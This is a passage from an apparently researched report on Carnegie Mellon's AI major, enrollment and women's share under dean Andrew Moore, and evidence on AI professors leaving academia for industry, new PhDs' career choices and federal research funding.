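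The program's published outline has changed little and still emphasizes computer science, mathematics, statistics, computational modeling, machine learning and symbolic computation. But students in other majors can now take AI as an additional major or a minor, so the number of AI majors no longer measures how many undergraduates study the subject in a structured way.

### AI majors elsewhere

When CMU announced the degree, Simmons said, "I'm sure we won't be the last." *AI Majors Surge Nationwide, Reshaping the Future of Tech Education* (Shein, 2025) reports that the United States had 193 bachelor's programs in AI by 2025, but gives no source for the number. Rice University described the AI degree it was starting that fall as one of "only a handful" (Piatek, *Rice to offer Bachelor of Science in artificial intelligence*). The larger count probably includes programs that combine AI with another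 field, such as the University at Buffalo's degree in AI and policy analysis.

Enrollment varies widely. MIT's major in AI and decision-making had almost 330 students in 2025 and was the university's second largest after computer science. At the University of California, San Diego, 150 first-year students signed up for a new AI major. The University at Buffalo (2026) announced that it had only 30 students in its seven new AI degrees but had admitted nearly 200 more for the fall of 2026. The University of South Florida's figure of about 3,000 covers a whole college that also teaches cybersecurity and other computing subjects.

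More AI programs opened in 2026. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster in the Age of AI* listed programs at Northwestern, Columbia and the University of Southern California. About 60 students at Northwestern had filled out an interest form when The Daily Northwestern published *Faculty, students look ahead to the new AI major* (2026), which named CMU and MIT as universities that had already expanded their AI programs. Syracuse added two AI bachelor's degrees that fall (Dwyer, *5 Things to Know About the University's Newest AI Degrees*, 2026).

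These programs are growing while computer science shrinks. The Computing Research Association's latest survey found a 12.9 percent drop in new computer science majors. Some students who choose AI would probably have studied computer science a few years earlier, so the new majors don't add an equal number of people to the field. San Diego may be an exception. It was the only University of California campus where computer science enrollment rose in 2025 and the only one with an AI major, although only about a fifth of applications to its computer science department were for AI.

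Simmons told the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle that interest in AI had surged in the 1980s and then collapsed, in what people called the "AI winter". He thought CMU might have delayed a separate AI major to be sure that AI was not another "flash in the pan" that would leave graduates with "nowhere to go". Before committing to the degree, the school asked some major companies about jobs. Almost all of them said they would hire as many graduates as CMU could produce.

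That answer covered only the jobs available during a boom. Simmons better addressed the danger of a later collapse by saying that AI majors learned enough core computer science to work anywhere. Leinbach's career gives this some support. Leinbach graduated with an AI degree in 1988, became a software developer, mostly outside AI, and found that the degree led to opportunities much as a computer science degree does.

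A similar argument has accompanied the recent expansion of AI degrees. The College Fix, a news site about higher education, reported that some experts were "sounding the alarm" as universities hurried to meet demand. It also quoted a defender of the new degrees as saying the goal was to teach students the foundations for building AI rather than how to use it. CMU's major fits that description because it requires mathematics and computer science. The defense is weaker for programs that teach less of either subject.

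### The school's growth under Moore

SCS took in 139 first-year students in 2014 and a record 211 in 2018, an increase of 52 percent. The university credited Moore with pushing for a larger and more diverse student body in response to demand for the school's graduates. Before he took office, a record of almost 6,200 people had already applied to enter in 2014. The growth continued after he left, with 257 entering in the fall of 2024 (Carnegie Mellon University's *Fall 2024 First-year, First-time, Full-time Enrollment by Race/Citizenship* (2024)).

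The share of women also began to rise before Moore became dean.

| Entering class | Women |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 21% |
| 2012 | 29% |
| 2013 | 34% |
| 2014 | 41% |
| 2016 | more than 48% |
| 2017 | 49.8% |

The figures through 2013 come from Carnegie Mellon University's *Women Comprise 40 Percent of Computer Science Majors* (2014). The university's *Class of 2018* (2014) reports 56 women among the 138 students in the class that entered in 2014, which the school admitted under Bryant. The share of women therefore rose 12 percentage points in the two years before Moore arrived and about nine in his first three years.

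When Moore left, the university said that women had reached parity with men in the last three entering classes. This slightly overstates the 2016 figure, when women were just over 48 percent, but is almost exactly right for 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Women Make Up Majority of CMU's Incoming Class* (2017). CBS News' *CMU Freshman Computer Science Program Bucks Gender Trends* reported a class of 102 women and 103 men, which matches the 2017 percentage. If that was the 2017 class, it had 46 more women and 21 more men than the 2014 class.

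Much of the groundwork dated from the late 1990s. The school broadened its admissions criteria and began recruiting through high schools, and women made up nearly 40 percent of the 2000 class. Their share then fell, partly because the dot-com crash reduced applications to computer science nationwide. Lenore Blum, a professor who joined in 1999, started Women@SCS, which gave women the mentors, contacts and role models that men already had. Blum rejected a different curriculum for women. "You change the culture -- not the curriculum," Blum told CNNMoney for *What pipeline problem?* (2016).

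In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Proportion of Undergraduate Women in Computer Science and Engineering Soars Above National Averages* (2016), Moore attributed the result to "two decades of constant focus by faculty, past and present". Nationally, women were 16.5 percent of undergraduates in the computer science programs surveyed in 2015, so CMU's increase was not simply part of a general trend. Under Moore, the share of women kept rising as the school admitted larger classes, and entering students' grades and test scores also improved.

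## Moore's return to Google and later evidence on academics in industry, 2018–2026

On 28 August 2018, at the start of the AI major's first semester, Moore emailed the school to announce that he was leaving. Aupperlee (2018) reported in *Andrew Moore to step down as dean* that he did not name his new employer but said it was not another university. He went back to Google to lead AI at its cloud computing division. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Moore gave up his professorship as well as the deanship, so he resigned rather than taking one of the leaves of absence he had defended. He later founded a start-up, Lovelace AI, and advised US Central Command on AI.

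The university gave two dates for Moore's departure. Spice (2018), in *Mitchell Named CMU's Interim Dean of School of Computer Science*, wrote that Moore would step down in November and that Tom Mitchell, who had led the Machine Learning Department until 2016, would be interim dean. Spice (2019), in *Hebert Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's Top-Ranked School of Computer Science*, wrote that Moore left at the end of 2018. Both could be right if he handed over the deanship before his employment ended. In August 2019 the provost thanked Mitchell for ten months as interim dean, which suggests that the handover came before the end of 2018.

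Martial Hebert became dean on 15 August 2019. He had directed the Robotics Institute through the Uber affair, and the institute's projected budget had since reached a record of nearly $90 million. The school had more than 270 faculty, up from the 250 Moore had cited in 2017, so hiring was still outpacing departures.

### Whether people come back

Moore had said that most professors who left for industry returned, but at least two of Uber's senior recruits went on to other companies. Peter Rander, who had moved from NREC to Uber, left in 2016 to co-found Argo AI, a self-driving company in Pittsburgh. Drew Bagnell, a CMU robotics professor who also joined Uber, co-founded the self-driving company Aurora. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, and Argo closed in 2022. Founders have more reason than most people to stay in industry, so these two careers are weak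 evidence about the rest of the 40.

A larger study, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022), offers indirect evidence about professors. The two finance researchers searched LinkedIn profiles for tenured and tenure-track AI professors in North America who had joined companies or founded start-ups between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 70 kept a university post. CMU lost 16, more than any other university, and all were tenured. The study recorded when each professor first took an industry position, but not whether they later came back.

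Sixteen departures in 15 years is far fewer than the five to 15 leaves a year that Moore reported. His figure covered the whole school and included short absences, while the LinkedIn search covered only AI and, in a check of four universities, found an average of 71 percent of the AI professors. The gap would make sense if most of the leaves were short or were taken by people outside AI, but neither count shows whether they were.

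In 2025, 13 percent of new hires in computing departments, or 55 people, came from industry, while 7.5 percent of departures were to industry, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Departments probably gained more people from industry than they lost to it. For losses to industry to reach 55, the 109 departments reporting would have needed an average of almost seven departures each, counting departures of every kind, and the median was two. But the survey does not separate returning professors from people who had never held a university post, and the association notes that most of these hires took jobs off the tenure track, such as teaching professorships. The survey therefore supports a weaker claim than Moore's, which was that the same people came back.

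### What happened to students after professors left

Gofman and Jin also tested whether students whose universities lose AI professors found fewer AI start-ups, an idea related to Moore's seed-corn problem. Their sample was 504 founders who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and started 432 AI companies. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2024.

For each university and year, they divided the number of AI professors who left by the number on the faculty, and averaged this rate over the years before a class graduated. They then estimated the equation

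ln(1 + E) = a + u + βD + φR + error

E is the number of that year's graduates who went on to found AI start-ups, D is the departure rate, and R is the rank of the university's computer science department. The term a accounts for differences between graduation years, and u accounts for lasting differences between universities, such as distance from Silicon Valley. A negative β means a university produces fewer founders after losing professors than its own record and the general trend would predict.

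For tenured professors who left in the six years before graduation, β was −2.596. Gofman and Jin multiplied this by 0.02, which they gave as one standard deviation of the departure rate, and reported a drop of about 5 percent in the number of founders. In their summary statistics, the standard deviation is 0.015, which would make the drop about 4 percent. At a university with 45 AI professors, the most in the sample, a rate of 0.015 means about four tenured departures in six years.

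The start-ups that students did found also raised less money. When tenured departures four to six years before a founder graduated were one standard deviation higher, early funding was 20 percent lower, a difference of $1.66 million relative to an average of $8.32 million.

Departures in the last three years before graduation had a weaker effect on funding and no significant effect on the number of founders. Gofman and Jin argue that students who overlapped with a professor had time to learn something from them before they left, while later students did not. This explanation fits master's students, whose programs last a year or two, better than doctoral students, many of whom would already have been enrolled four to six years before they graduated.

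Other results support the idea that lost teaching was the cause. The effect was stronger at universities with top-ten computer science departments, and when the professors who left worked on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI. Graduates of the same universities founded as many start-ups in other parts of information technology as before, so a general decline at the university is unlikely to be the cause. Recent departures had the smallest effect, though they should have had the largest if the cause was students following their professors into industry.

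The study still gives only partial support to Moore's warning. Professors choose when to leave, so the researchers could not rule out every other explanation for their results. They also counted start-ups, while Moore feared a shortage of experts, and a graduate who joins Google instead of founding a company is still an expert. Universities that lost AI professors showed no significant fall in the number of new doctoral students who won prestigious fellowships, so strong students kept coming. CMU lost the most professors but still ranked fourth for graduates who founded AI start-ups. The study also left out research professors and staff engineers, so it does not cover most of the people Uber hired.

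*The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021), an article about the research for the University of Rochester, described two further results that bear on Moore's case for circulation. When a university replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing, the number of start-ups did not change measurably. This supports Moore's confidence in a school that could hire as well as SCS. But professors who kept a university post while working in industry did more harm than those who left completely. Gofman suggested that they had less time for students and that their universities could not hire full-time replacements. A leave of absence also keeps the post occupied, because the professor has the right to return. Gofman gave no figures for either result, so they deserve less weight than the main findings.

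### Too few candidates or too few posts

At the Senate, Moore had blamed departures on industry pay and scarce research money. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, later examined why universities struggled to teach everyone who wanted to study AI. CSET called Uber's hiring at CMU perhaps the most famous case of companies taking academics, but concluded that such cases received too much attention. In its view, the main problem was that universities had not created enough faculty posts.

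Between 2011 and 2020, the number of students in the computer science departments it examined tripled, from 60,661 to 182,262. Faculty grew by only 43 percent, from 4,363 to 6,230, so the number of students per faculty member doubled from about 14 to 29. Departments did not find it harder to fill posts after industry increased its spending on AI around 2012, as they should have if companies were draining the supply of professors. Since 2008 they had generally filled 70 to 80 percent of their tenure-track openings within a year. The proportion of departing faculty who went to industry had stayed between 11 and 18 percent a year since 2003.

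CSET found a similar pattern among new computer science PhDs. By 2020, more than three went into industry for each one who took an academic job. But the number entering academia had stayed between about 170 and 260 a year since 2000, which could mean the number of openings had hardly changed. In a 2020 survey of 398 doctoral students specializing in AI, 71 percent were interested in a research career at a university, compared with 90 percent for industry research.

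This evidence has several weaknesses, some of which CSET pointed out. Most of it covers computer science as a whole, because nobody keeps a reliable count of AI faculty. If two universities each hire a professor from the other, both searches count as successes although the supply has not grown. Students who say they are interested in academic careers may still turn down an academic salary. The proportion of faculty who leave can also stay steady while the kind of people leaving changes. Gofman and Jin found that at universities losing AI professors, those who left accounted for about 5 percent of the AI faculty's citations until 2011 and almost 19 percent by 2018.

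CSET also attributed the lack of posts to tight university budgets and slow growth in federal spending on computer science research. It therefore disagreed with Moore more about the pull of industry than about the shortage of public money.

The enrollment boom has since ended. In 2025 the number of new computer science students fell by 10.3 percent at master's level and 15 percent at doctoral level, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The number of tenure-track faculty also fell at every rank from the year before. Departments filled 78 percent of their openings for assistant professors, in line with the rate CSET had reported. Among unfilled posts of all kinds, the most common reason was that candidates turned down the offer (46 percent), while 21 percent stayed empty because departments found no suitable person. Departments were trying to fill these posts,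 which fits Moore's account better than CSET's, but the survey does not show whether the candidates chose a company or another university.

### Where new PhDs go

More new AI PhDs have recently taken jobs in academia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, reported that 65 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2024, down from 77 percent in 2022. The number going into industry barely changed, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI thought this challenged the idea of a brain drain.

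The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* shows a similar fall in industry's share of all computing PhDs through 2024 but a sharp rise in 2025, which is a reason for caution.

| Year | New AI PhDs entering industry | New AI PhDs entering academia | Industry's share of all new computing PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 (77%) | 79 (22%) | 63.1% |
| 2023 | 278 (72%) | 103 (27%) | 60.0% |
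| 2024 | 288 (65%) | 145 (33%) | 54.8% |
| 2025 | no figure | no figure | 61.4% |

The AI percentages exclude people who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work. Including them lowers industry's share in 2024 to just under 63 percent. The share also depends on who counts as an AI graduate. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) used a broader definition. It reported that American universities produced 4,854 AI-relevant PhDs in 2022 and that 70 percent took private-sector jobs in 2023.

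The annual survey behind the table is also incomplete. On average, 73 percent of American institutions respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Departments did not know where 28 percent of the 2025 computing PhD graduates from American universities had gone. An academic job may be a temporary research position. In 2025, 38 percent of new assistant professors were recent postdoctoral researchers and only 17 percent came straight from a PhD, so many of the graduates who chose academia in 2024 still have to decide whether to stay.

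### Federal research money

The United States does not appear to have adopted Moore's star grants. The Defense Department's Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which already existed when Moore testified, also supports leading researchers for several years, but it covers many sciences and makes only a few awards a year. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding AI research institutes in 2020, but these awards go to teams, often from several universities, rather than to individuals.

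CMU's total research support nevertheless grew after Moore left, rising by 24 percent between fiscal years 2020 and 2025 to more than $650 million. But in August 2025 CMU's president, Farnam Jahanian, told staff that new federal awards were declining markedly. The university had cut $33 million from its spending for the year, partly because graduate enrollment was lower than expected, and was limiting new faculty hiring to "strategic needs". Jahanian also warned that a proposed 15 percent cap on federal payments for overhead would cost CMU another $40 million a year.

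The slowdown continued in 2026, although Congress had rejected large cuts to the research agencies for that fiscal year. In the first seven months of the fiscal year, NSF made 25 percent as many awards as its average for the same months of the previous five years, and committed 43 percent as much money. In a message on 5 May 2026, Jahanian called the changing federal research environment the most significant pressure on Carnegie Mellon.
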